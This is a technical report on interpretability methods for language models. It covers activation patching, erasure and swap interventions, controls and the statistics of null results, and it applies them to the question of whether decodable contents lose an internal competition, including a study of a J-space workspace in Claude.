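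The next layer may also undo a change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, and the amount it cancels depends on how strong that output is. In some directions the correction is one for one, so if an experimenter adds 3, the next layer subtracts 3. Reading the activations again a few layers later would show whether the change had survived.

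### When an unused content looks used

Patching can also make a network use a direction that it normally ignores. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input. For an input x, the hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. If we patch along the direction halfway between these two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch only uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, but this makes it look as though the direction carries the input.

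Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John then gives something to someone. The model should complete these with "Mary", and it uses information about which name came first to do so. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the right name's log-odds lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the wrong name had higher log-odds than the right one after patching.

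| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the small network in one layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next matrix multiplies by zero. If the model uses the direction, removing this part should make little difference, as was the case in the residual stream. In the small network's hidden units, removing it eliminated most of the effect. Replacing one direction in those units also had a large effect even though replacing all the units at once had none, which is suspicious.

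Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects correct explanations. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the input. Without its disconnected part, this direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the shortened direction at less than unit length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because removing the disconnected part from each leaves the same direction. The test therefore cannot tell the two directions apart in the toy network, though this does not undermine the large difference found in GPT-2.

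Wu and colleagues also argue that a patch reveals nothing if it changes at most 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection by pointing out that several components usually share a job, so a component that consistently removes half the lead is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This seems right, because a count of changed answers can miss large changes in the lead.

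The deeper disagreement is about what counts as unused. A network that computes x − x + x gives the same output as one that copies x once, and Wu and colleagues see no reason to call the two cancelling copies an illusion. They think the small network in GPT-2 may likewise contain two uses of the name order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. For the purposes of this report, a content whose effects always cancel is inert in ordinary runs, even if a patch can disturb the balance and change the output.

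One can look for dormant paths by checking whether the patched activation resembles anything the model produces by itself. In the toy network, (3, 2, 1) does not, because the second unit is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that an unnatural activation can be harmless, but that it can also awaken hidden pathways and so mislead the experimenter. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures how far a patched activation a lies from normal ones as

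D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)],

where μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ describes how they vary together. It flags values above 2 by default, and treats the patch as suspect if it also has a sizeable effect. A fixed threshold is risky, because ordinary activations in a space of d dimensions typically lie at a distance of about √d. It would be safer to compare the patched activation with normal ones that played no part in estimating μ and Σ.

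### Controls, and how complete an intervention is

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, distinguish two ways an intervention can go wrong. It is incomplete if it leaves some of the target content in place, and unselective if it damages other contents. They tested several methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the missing verb must match "boy", not "keys". They changed the encoded grammatical number of the subject and checked the result with separately trained probes.

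For a swap, they define completeness as

c = 1 − δ,

where δ is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the probabilities that the checking probe gives and the intended ones. A perfect swap from singular to plural would make the probe certain of "plural". For erasure, the intended result is equal probabilities for all k possible values, and they rescale the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1:

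c = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] δ.

Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes a probe's probabilities for the other noun, and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores. These are results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
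| Repeated linear erasure, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Another linear erasure method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Swaps were more reliable than erasure in nearly every layer. In the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, nonlinear swaps did best.

The low scores for erasure may partly reflect the way Canby and colleagues measured it. The subject of an English sentence is either singular or plural, so the probe used to check the erasure was never trained on anything like an erased activation. If it confidently classified every erased activation as singular, completeness would be zero, even though the activations no longer distinguished singular from plural. Training a new probe after erasure, as Jiang does, avoids this problem.

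Poor selectivity is mainly a problem for claims that a model uses a content, because the damage may have come from losing something else. Claims that a model does not use a content depend more on whether the erasure was complete. If an erasure removes the content along with much else and the outputs still do not change, the null result is stronger than if it had removed the content alone.

A positive control shows that the intervention can work. The best one applies the same intervention to the same content in a prompt where the answer depends on that content. For "bank", one would find a question that depends on the financial sense and confirm that erasing the same directions at the same layer and strength changes the answer. If it does not, the null result for the sentence about mooring a boat is only weak evidence that the model does not use the financial sense there.

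The bracket study includes a control of this kind. Sharma and colleagues also erased the direction for the type of bracket that needed closing, which a probe had decoded with perfect accuracy, and this had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. They conclude that the model uses this information in its attention and not in the residual stream. But the output head reads only the residual stream, so the bracket type must be there for the model to predict it. More likely, the erasure was incomplete. If it failed for a content that the model certainly needs, the null results for depth and distance are also weaker evidence that the model does not use them.

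Another check is to erase random directions of the same number and size as those erased for the content. If erasing the content does no more damage than erasing the random directions, there is no evidence that the model uses the content. If neither erasure does any damage, the result shows only that the model tolerates small losses.

### How small an effect the data can rule out

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so it is better to report how large it could still be. If an intervention changes the answer with probability p, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

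p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no changes in 200 trials, the upper limit on how often the effect occurs is about 1.5%. For a large number of trials n, the limit is close to 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images, so even if no predictions changed in the final layers, the effect could still occur in up to 14% of cases.

This holds only if the trials are independent. Two hundred prompts that use one template and ten countries are better evidence about the template than about countries in general. When no answers have changed, resampling the data can't replace the formula. Darade and Thorat resampled their three networks and got a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for unchanged answers, which is inevitable when all three networks score 100%. They describe their intervals as summaries of how the networks vary, and the true rate of changed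 answers could still be above zero.

For shifts in probability, the experimenter can give a confidence interval for the average change in log-odds and compare it with the positive control. Suppose the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, and the same erasure shifts the log-odds by 3 when the task requires the content. Any remaining effect is then at most about 2% of the effect in normal use.

The experimenter should decide in advance how small an effect has to be to count as none, with separate limits for changed answers and for shifts in probability. A content's effect could stay within the first limit but exceed the second, as we would expect if the content lost the competition but still had the kind of influence seen in priming. Its effect could also stay within both limits because the task never called for the content.

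## How to tell a defeated content from an unneeded one

When a content is decodable but careful interventions on it leave the model's answers unchanged, a lost competition is only one possible reason.

### Six explanations for the same result

When a model doesn't use a decodable content, the most common reason is probably that the task did not need it. A model answering a question about a car's colour does not need the country the driver lives in, even if it has worked out the country. The content may also be a by-product of the input, like the information about finance that the embedding of "bank" carries into every sentence. The model might use an unneeded content at another time, but a by-product may never have been in a form that the model uses.

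Some contents go unused because a late layer works them out after the earlier layers that could have used them have already run. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that answers in steps must work out that the performer is John Lennon, then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The researchers collected questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. To look for Lennon, they copied the activation at "Imagine" into a second prompt that led the model to describe whatever the activation encoded. Across six models, they found the intermediate answer in 41% to 78% of these failures.

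In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at around layer 9 when the model got the whole question right and around layer 12 when it got it wrong. Important information began moving from that position to the end of the prompt at around layer 10 in the successes and layer 7 in the failures. In the failures, then, the information tended to move before the intermediate answer was ready, which suggests why the model got the question wrong. However, in two of the six models the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

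Biran and colleagues then took activations from later layers and inserted them at the same position in earlier layers, so the model could process them again. This "back-patching" could correct 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. These figures are generous, because they count a failure as corrected if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. Still, back-patching copies the whole activation, including any rival content, so a correction is some evidence that the content came too late and was not defeated.

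A content may also go unused because no later part of the network has learned to read it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes could already read the variable each task was about almost perfectly in models of all six sizes. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, this did not affect the model's preference for the right answer detectably more than pushing along random directions did. Xun concludes that later layers increasingly ignore what the probe reads. If so, the content could not have lost a competition, because nothing would have read it even without a rival.

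However, the largest model's output scores came to track the same variable fairly well by the end of training, so some information about it reaches the output. The experiment shows only that one direction at one layer has little influence. The measurement is also coarse in large models, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The largest effect anywhere in the study was a change of 0.016 in the right answer's lead over the best alternative, while random directions typically changed this lead by about 0.03 in the two largest models.

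A small circuit can also suppress a content without competition from another content. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, in GPT-2 Small. When the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love" because the word is already there. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its score, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers could explain 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text this way. An experimenter could decode "love" before the head acts and then find that the model writes something else, but "war" did not keep "love" out, because the head lowers the scores of words that earlier layers predict and that are already in the text, whatever the alternatives are.

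The remaining explanation is that the content lost its place in a shared workspace. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Effect of removing the rival | More specific sign |
|---|---|---|
| The task did not need the content | None | A different question brings it into use |
| It is a by-product of the input | None | The input embeddings account for the probe's score |
| It arrived too late | None | Back-patching brings it into use |
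| Nothing has learned to read it | None | It has no effect in any prompt |
| A local circuit suppressed it | None, unless the rival drives the circuit | Disabling the circuit brings it into use |
| It lost its place in a workspace | Several unrelated uses return | Rivals of unrelated kinds also keep it out |

### Removing the rival

To test for a competition, the experimenter leaves the prompt unchanged and lets the model run until probes can find both contents. The experimenter then erases the rival at every position it has reached and checks whether the other content now affects the output. In the sentence about mooring a boat at the bank, the experimenter would erase the riverside sense and test whether the model's answer then depends on the financial one.

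Let E be the effect on the output of erasing or swapping the supposed loser. The evidence for a competition is the difference

R = E(rival removed) − E(rival present).

The model might start to give the answer that the loser supports for some other reason. For example, it might call the place a business simply because businesses are common. If the financial sense is responsible, erasing it as well should make the answer less likely again.

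A positive R can still be misleading because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, so removing one large component makes everything else larger. If the rival accounts for 36% of the vector's squared length, erasing it shortens the vector by 20%, and rescaling then makes every other content 1.25 times as strong. This alone could push a weak content over a threshold. To control for this, the experimenter should either erase an unrelated content of the same size in a separate run and subtract its effect on E, or replace the rival with something irrelevant of the same size.

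The output probabilities create a similar problem because they must add up to 1. Suppose "war" has a probability of 0.80, "love" has 0.10 and all other words together have 0.10. If the experimenter rules out "war", the probability of "love" rises to 0.50 even though its score has not changed. Comparing "love" with all the remaining words together avoids this problem, since the odds are 1 to 1 both before and after.

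Two contents may also support the same answer, with the model relying on one and using the other only as a backup. McDougall and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 Small, using the same sort of sentences about Mary and John as Makelov and colleagues. Three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled them, other heads that had previously done little began to support the same name. Heads that had been suppressing the name also suppressed it less, because earlier layers no longer predicted it as strongly. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation. An experimenter can avoid mistaking a backup for a defeated content by choosing a rival that calls for a different answer.

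### Keeping the need constant

Removing the rival may also create a need for the content. If the question is what kind of place the bank is, the riverside sense is enough to answer it. Once that sense is removed, the model may use the financial sense, which wasn't needed before. The financial sense would then look defeated, although it had only been unneeded.

The solution is to ask a question that needs the supposed loser both before and after the rival's removal. For example, the experimenter could ask whether the last word of the sentence has a meaning to do with money. The two explanations then make different predictions:

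| Question | Rival | If the content was unneeded | If the content was defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not need the content | Present | Unused | Unused |
| Needs the content | Present | Used | Unused |
| Needs the content | Removed | Used | Used |

Only the second row distinguishes between the explanations. The third row is still necessary because a content that stays unused even then may have become available too late to be used, or the model may have no component that reads it.

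This test can be better controlled in language models than in people. Most language models cannot attend to later positions, so the activations within a passage are the same whatever question follows it. The experimenter can therefore change which content the task requires without changing how the model first encoded either one.

The question may still help the content to win, just as people notice a hidden square once someone asks about it. A defeated content would then look unneeded. A question that requires both contents, as in the attentional blink, would be a better test. Dehaene and colleagues propose a similar test for language models. If the workspace is limited, holding one concept should make it harder to hold another. The comparison needs a control for difficulty, because two questions are harder than one even without a shared store. For instance, the experimenter could repeat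 the rival in the question, so that the model has to give two answers without remembering both contents.

### Looking for a switch

Instead of removing the rival completely, the experimenter can vary the strength of both contents. If c is the direction that encodes the supposed loser and d the direction that encodes the rival, the activation becomes

h = r + ac + bd,

where a and b are the two strengths and r is everything else. The experimenter increases a until the loser begins to affect the answer, then repeats this for different values of b.

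If the content was only too weak, the value of *a* at which it comes into use should not depend on the rival's strength. If the two compete, a stronger rival should raise that value, and the rival should lose its influence as the content comes into use. These predictions help to distinguish the transformer's version of a subliminal content from its version of a preconscious one.

Ignition should also be sudden. To test this, Dehaene and colleagues suggest presenting a stimulus at graded strengths and checking whether early layers respond gradually while the workspace switches on at a threshold. At the threshold, results should fall into two clusters, with few in between. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a switch of this general kind in Claude.

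But a switch can also come from a single attention head. A head converts scores into weights that add up to 1, and this conversion exaggerates differences. If two positions' scores differ by 1, the positions receive about 73% and 27% of the head's attention. If the scores differ by 5, the split is about 99.3% and 0.7%. A small local circuit can therefore select one content over another almost completely, even without a workspace.

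### One circuit or many uses

A content that loses a competition for a workspace should become unavailable to many processes at once, whereas one that loses a competition for a single circuit should remain available elsewhere. In a commentary published with that of Dehaene and colleagues, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long similarly distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream. Representations in a mere set may become accessible through independent mechanisms and have little influence on one another, while in a stream, shared mechanisms control what enters and the current contents influence what enters next. Several independent circuits could likewise each ignore the same content, which would look like one general exclusion.

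The experimenter should therefore test several unrelated uses. If the defeated content is France, the questions could ask for its capital, currency and official language. The answers should be different words, because a circuit that suppresses "France" near the output would affect every question with that answer but would not directly affect "Paris", "euro" or "French".

The uses should also return together when the rival is removed. Suppose each of four uses returns in half of the prompts. If the four depend on independent circuits, all of them should return together in only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of prompts. If a single mechanism controls them, the figure should be close to 50%. Real results are likely to fall in between, partly because some prompts are easier than others for every question. The experimenter can avoid this problem by weakening the rival step by step within each prompt and checking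 whether all the uses return at the same point.

Even this would not establish a workspace. Attention might have failed to carry "France" from its original position to the end of the prompt, which would prevent all the uses without any limit on capacity. Testing different kinds of rival content can help. If only other countries keep "France" from being used, they may be competing with it for a circuit that handles one country at a time. If unrelated content such as an animal or a date can also do this, a store shared by different kinds of content becomes more plausible.

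Small local effects such as priming are another clue. If erasing the financial sense of "bank" makes "loan" slightly less likely later in the text, something in the model reads that sense. But an unneeded content could have the same effect, so the effect doesn't show that the content lost a competition.

Measuring priming before and after removing the rival content is more informative. On the workspace account, the removal should restore the defeated content's general uses but change its priming little, because priming did not depend on the workspace. If priming grows as much as the other effects, the removal may have just made the content stronger.

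### A worked example

How much each result should change one's mind depends on how likely it is under the other explanations. The numbers below are all invented. "Defeated" means that a rival kept the content out of use, in a workspace or a local circuit. "Unneeded" covers every other explanation of a genuine null, and "false null" means that the model uses the content but the intervention failed to show this.

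Suppose that an experimenter initially gives these explanations probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. An intervention on the content then leaves the outputs unchanged. The chance of this result is 0.90 if the content was defeated, 0.95 if it was unneeded and 0.90 if the null is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of defeat becomes

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.18 / 0.925 ≈ 0.19.

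The result has barely changed the probability, because all three explanations predicted it almost equally well.

Next, the experimenter removes the rival, and the content comes into use. Suppose the chance of this is 0.70 if the content was defeated, 0.05 if it was unneeded and 0.20 if the null was false. The last figure is above zero because removing the rival might disturb the network enough for the intervention to start working. The table gives the probabilities at each stage, including those for the case where the content stays unused after the removal. Some columns do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

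| Explanation | At first | After the null | Removal restores use | Removal does not restore use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Unneeded | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| False null | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Defeat is now the most likely explanation, but it is far from certain, and the main alternative is a false null. Better checks on the intervention would therefore help more than another null result. If positive controls had reduced the initial probability of a false null to 0.05, and the other two explanations had kept their ratio, the same results would have raised the probability of defeat to about 0.81.

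The conclusion also depends on keeping the need for the content constant. If that need changes when the experimenter removes the rival, an unneeded content is more likely to come into use. Raising that chance from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the final probability that the content was defeated from 0.62 to 0.46.

### Does an unused state represent anything?

The idea of a content that is present but unused also faces a philosophical objection. If nothing in the network uses a state, the state may have no content for the network, and the experimenter may have found only a correlation.

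The opposing view, which *Decoding the Brain* calls the decoder's dictum, is that being able to decode information from patterns of brain activity is good evidence that the patterns represent it. One argument for the dictum is that a single neuron could plausibly do what a linear classifier does, so information the classifier can read is also available to the brain. But information can be available without anything using it.

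de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argue that researchers often treat themselves as the receiver of a signal when they should ask whether another part of the brain receives it. Their example is the map-like layout of the visual cortex, where neurons that respond to neighbouring places in the visual field lie close together. A researcher can work out where an object is from the location of the active neurons. It is much less clear how the physical location of a neuron could inform other parts of the brain, and some patients with intact maps have severe difficulty with spatial judgements.

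Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies similar ideas to language models and proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the activation for a particular input can be wrong about the property.

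The test for use is a form of erasure. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

These views create a dilemma for anyone looking for losing contents. A supposed losing content with no effects fails the criterion of use and may not represent anything for the network, but one with effects is not completely inert.

One reply is that a content that loses the competition can have local effects, such as priming, but no general ones. De-Wit and colleagues leave room for this, since they do not require every signal to affect behaviour directly. They consider the next visual area a more plausible receiver of signals from the primary visual cortex than the motor cortex that moves the hand. Harding's criterion is also relative to a task, so a content can be used in one task and not in another.

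This reply succeeds if the experimenter can find the local effect. Some component has to do something different because of the content, so a trace that persists in the residual stream is not enough. Even a local effect shows only that the network represents the content, and the experimenter still needs the other tests to show that the content lost a competition.

A second reply is that the content would have had effects if it had won the competition. Harding's account gives this some support, because it attributes information to a pattern of activations across many inputs, not to a single activation. An activation could therefore represent finance even when the model does not use it, provided that the model uses the same pattern on other occasions. De-Wit and colleagues likewise object to signals that never influence anything else.

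Without restrictions, this reply is too permissive, because almost any decodable information would affect the output if the network had different weights. The variable that Xun's probes detected would have affected the output if later layers had learned to read the probe's direction, but that does not make it a defeated content. A content is defeated only if it would have had effects in the same network, with the same prompt and question, had only the rival been missing. Researchers can test this by removing the rival.

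The reply also depends on the content being encoded the same way when it loses as when it wins, which is another reason to check that a probe trained on one kind of prompt also works on the other. The experimenter must define the task to include both kinds. If the task included only prompts in which the content loses, the content would fail Harding's criterion of use even if the model relied on it everywhere else.

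## Reportable and unreportable contents in Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a large set of experiments on what Claude can put into words and what it only processes. To say that a content lost an internal competition is to claim that it is present, that it is inert and that a rival defeated it. The results bear on all three claims, although Gurnee and colleagues were not looking for losing contents.

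Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 lies 38% of the way through the network. J-space, their candidate for the workspace, holds meaningful content only between about layers 38 and 92. Before layer 38 the J-lens gives mostly noise, and after layer 92 it mostly gives the next word.

To change a content, they exchange two J-lens vectors, the directions associated with single words. Suppose the columns of a matrix V are the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby". The researchers find the two numbers c that best describe how far the activation h extends along each vector, then compute

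h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two numbers. If h has 4 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", h′ has 1 of "soccer" and 4 of "rugby". Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays as it was.

### Splitting a concept in two

In one experiment, Claude silently chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. Replacing the chosen item's J-lens vector with another item's usually put that other item among Claude's five most likely answers. J-lens vectors can therefore change what Claude reports, but other encodings of the same concept might do so equally well.

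The researchers measured each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, which is a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights chosen to approximate it, and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of the variance.

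The researchers did something similar for unspoken steps in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For each such intermediate concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. The J-space part, built from 25 vectors, accounted for about 10–15% of the variance.

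The table shows how often each kind of swap worked. In the naming task, success means the new item reached the top five answers. In the reasoning task, which used 90 prompts, it means the answer implied by the new intermediate ranked first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Reasoning through an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
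| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, the remainder nearly satisfies the first two claims. It carries most of the information that distinguishes the concept from others, and swapping it rarely changes what Claude names. But its content did not lose a competition. When Claude names soccer, soccer is in the J-space, and the remainder is a second encoding of the same concept.

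The naming result is also less surprising than it looks from the numbers. The J-lens finds directions by their average effect on words, so whatever it leaves out should affect words less. The researchers also gave all the changes the same size, but the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part in the original concept vectors. The remainder might therefore contribute more in ordinary runs than the table shows.

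A second experiment makes this unlikely. The researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added a concept's vector while it read the prompt, and asked what it detected. The part of the vector in J-space produced correct reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did. The rest of the vector produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

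The reasoning result depends less on how the lens works, because the intermediate word is never the output. The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of intermediates took effect earlier than swaps of answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. Claude therefore seems to use the intermediate before it has the answer.

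In a commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers a related alternative, that a model might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction to get Paris without ever identifying France as a separate step. Nanda thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely for Claude. But when he replicated the study's core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer and swapping the intermediate worked about equally well on some prompts, so the alternative remains possible for Qwen.

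For losing contents, the most interesting result is the drop in the remainder's effect from 28% to 6% when the J-space could not change. This suggests that later layers normally read the altered remainder and write the new concept into the J-space. Suppose the unspoken step is China and the researchers make the remainder encode France. France can then enter the J-space and redirect the answer, but if they hold the J-space at its original values, France stays outside it and rarely affects the answer.

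France behaved as a content that had lost a competition to China should, but the researchers had kept it out of the J-space themselves. The experiment shows that exclusion from the J-space would be enough to make a content nearly inert for this kind of question, without showing that Claude ever excludes one by itself.

### The language of a passage and the length of a line

Two other experiments kept the content fixed and varied the task. In one, Claude read a passage whose language was obvious but never stated, and the researchers swapped that language for another in the J-space. In the other, Claude read text with line breaks, and they swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The table gives one example of each.

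| Task | Is the content readable in the J-space? | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Claude still writes Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Claude still detects a French sentence |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right width | No | The line breaks do not move |
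| Give the length of a line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes | "F" becomes "S" |

Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in all four tasks, but swapping it had an effect in only two. In the other two, "Spanish" was decodable but apparently unused. It was in the J-space, so it had not lost the internal competition. Claude clearly uses the language to continue the passage, but it must get this information from somewhere else, so it does not need the copy in the J-space.

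The null result has limits. The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so attention could still retrieve the language from the passage. Even if none of the eight passages' continuations changed, the true rate of change could be as high as 31%. Nanda also expects J-lens vectors to match a model's own directions only approximately. If so, removing one would leave part of the concept behind. However, the same swap was strong enough to change the answers about the language on essentially every trial.

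Arithmetic is another case. For "(4+17)*2+7=", the lens shows "seventeen", but swapping it for another number has almost no effect on the answer. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled", by contrast, changes the answer from 49 to 70. Claude seems to do the first addition outside the J-space, even though one of the numbers is readable there.

A model can also recall facts it turns out not to need. Nanda describes earlier research which found that when a language model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him at the word "Jordan", including basketball and Chicago, before the later text determines which are needed. If that text is about his sport, an experimenter could still decode Chicago and find that the output does not depend on it.

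Line length is the opposite case. Claude uses it to decide where to break lines, while the lens shows no numbers. When a question requires the length, numbers become readable, and swapping them changes the answer. The results were similar across eleven passages. Since the length entered the J-space as soon as a question required it, the simplest explanation is that it had not been needed there before. To show that the length had lost a competition, the researchers would have had to find something that kept it out even when the question required it.

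A test for losing contents should use a separate probe, and a further experiment did. The researchers trained probes for four properties of a text, including its tense and its programming language, and removed the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. When Claude read a sentence in the past tense, the tense probe's reading rose by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list of words. When Claude read JavaScript with an instruction to imagine it was Python, the lens showed "python" much more strongly, but the Python probe's reading hardly changed.

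So a probe finds some contents that the J-lens does not. But other experiments in the study suggest that Claude uses tense in ordinary writing, since it continued a passage in the past tense whether or not "past" was readable. Nothing suggests that another content had displaced tense.

A broader experiment fits the same pattern. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words Claude was about to write, and tested Claude on fourteen tasks. At the strongest setting, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but it hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a text. Claude also coped much better with math problems when it could write out the steps.

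Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic", and suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that does not need the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition. That claim is informative only if one can say beforehand which tasks are automatic, and they acknowledge that they cannot do this for many practical tasks.

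### Keeping a word out of the answer

A decodable content can play a part in producing a model's answer even when the model says something else. In one experiment that shows this, Claude read a sentence that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one.

Erasing "France" from the J-space in the early workspace layers (38 to 54) left Claude able to name France when asked to. But when Claude had to name a country other than France, its probability of saying "France" rose roughly fivefold across 63 items. Erasing a different concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Claude had apparently been using its representation of France to avoid saying "France".

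In an ordinary run of the avoidance task, then, Claude names another country, but its representation of France still affects the output. Erasing that representation makes Claude say "France" more often, so an experimenter who checked only for a decrease would have missed the effect.

The study also has Claude choose between two strategies named in the prompt. Claude sees a series of choices ending in A, learns whether the last outcome made it happy or sad, and then either repeats A or switches to B. The lens strongly shows words for the strategy the outcome calls for, and exchanging the two strategies reverses the choice. The rejected strategy was a candidate because the prompt named it. But Gurnee and colleagues report no separate probe for it, so their results don't show whether it survived outside the J-space or was never active after Claude read the outcome.

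### Two countries in one word

The clearest evidence of a competition comes from an artificial kind of ambiguity. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input embedding with a mixture of two:

mixture = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A,

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two countries and α runs from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

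At each layer they measured where the resulting activation h lay between the activations for the two unmixed countries, h_A and h_B. One can write this as

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|².

The share is 0 for country B alone and 1 for country A alone. In early layers it rose smoothly with α, so a mixture near the middle gave a share near the middle. From about layer 38, the share stayed near 0 as α increased, then jumped to near 1 at a threshold. When the researchers set α to the most ambiguous value for each pair, the shares in the later layers clustered near 0 and 1, which means Claude had settled on one country in each sentence instead of representing half of each.

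This partly answers the doubts about ignition that Dehaene and Naccache raised in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues added analyses after the first draft of that commentary, and in the final version Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space quickly settles on one of the two possibilities.

Even so, the mixtures differ from the test that Dehaene and Naccache called decisive, which was to show a model an image at increasing contrast. A faint image can fail to enter the workspace, but with a mixture, some country is readable even when the input is most ambiguous. The experiment therefore shows how Claude chooses between two readings, but not whether a clear content can fail to enter the workspace because something else is already in it.

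The switch may also be a local correction. A mixture of two embeddings does not match any word Claude has read, and the early layers may pull it towards the nearest familiar country. The switch becomes steadily sharper between about layers 21 and 42, so it begins before the J-space holds much content. It also happens outside the J-space, although a little later and less sharply. Neither fact rules out a workspace, but one would expect both if an ordinary circuit were identifying the input word.

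The losing country seems to vanish. By the middle of the workspace layers, both the J-space part of the activation and the rest of it have moved close to the winner. A loser that is gone from the activations fails the first claim, so it does not count as present but inert.

That conclusion depends on a measure along only one line in a high-dimensional space. The losing country could leave a trace at right angles to that line, and the study does not report a separate probe for it. To look for one, researchers could train a classifier on ordinary sentences about each country and apply it to the mixtures.

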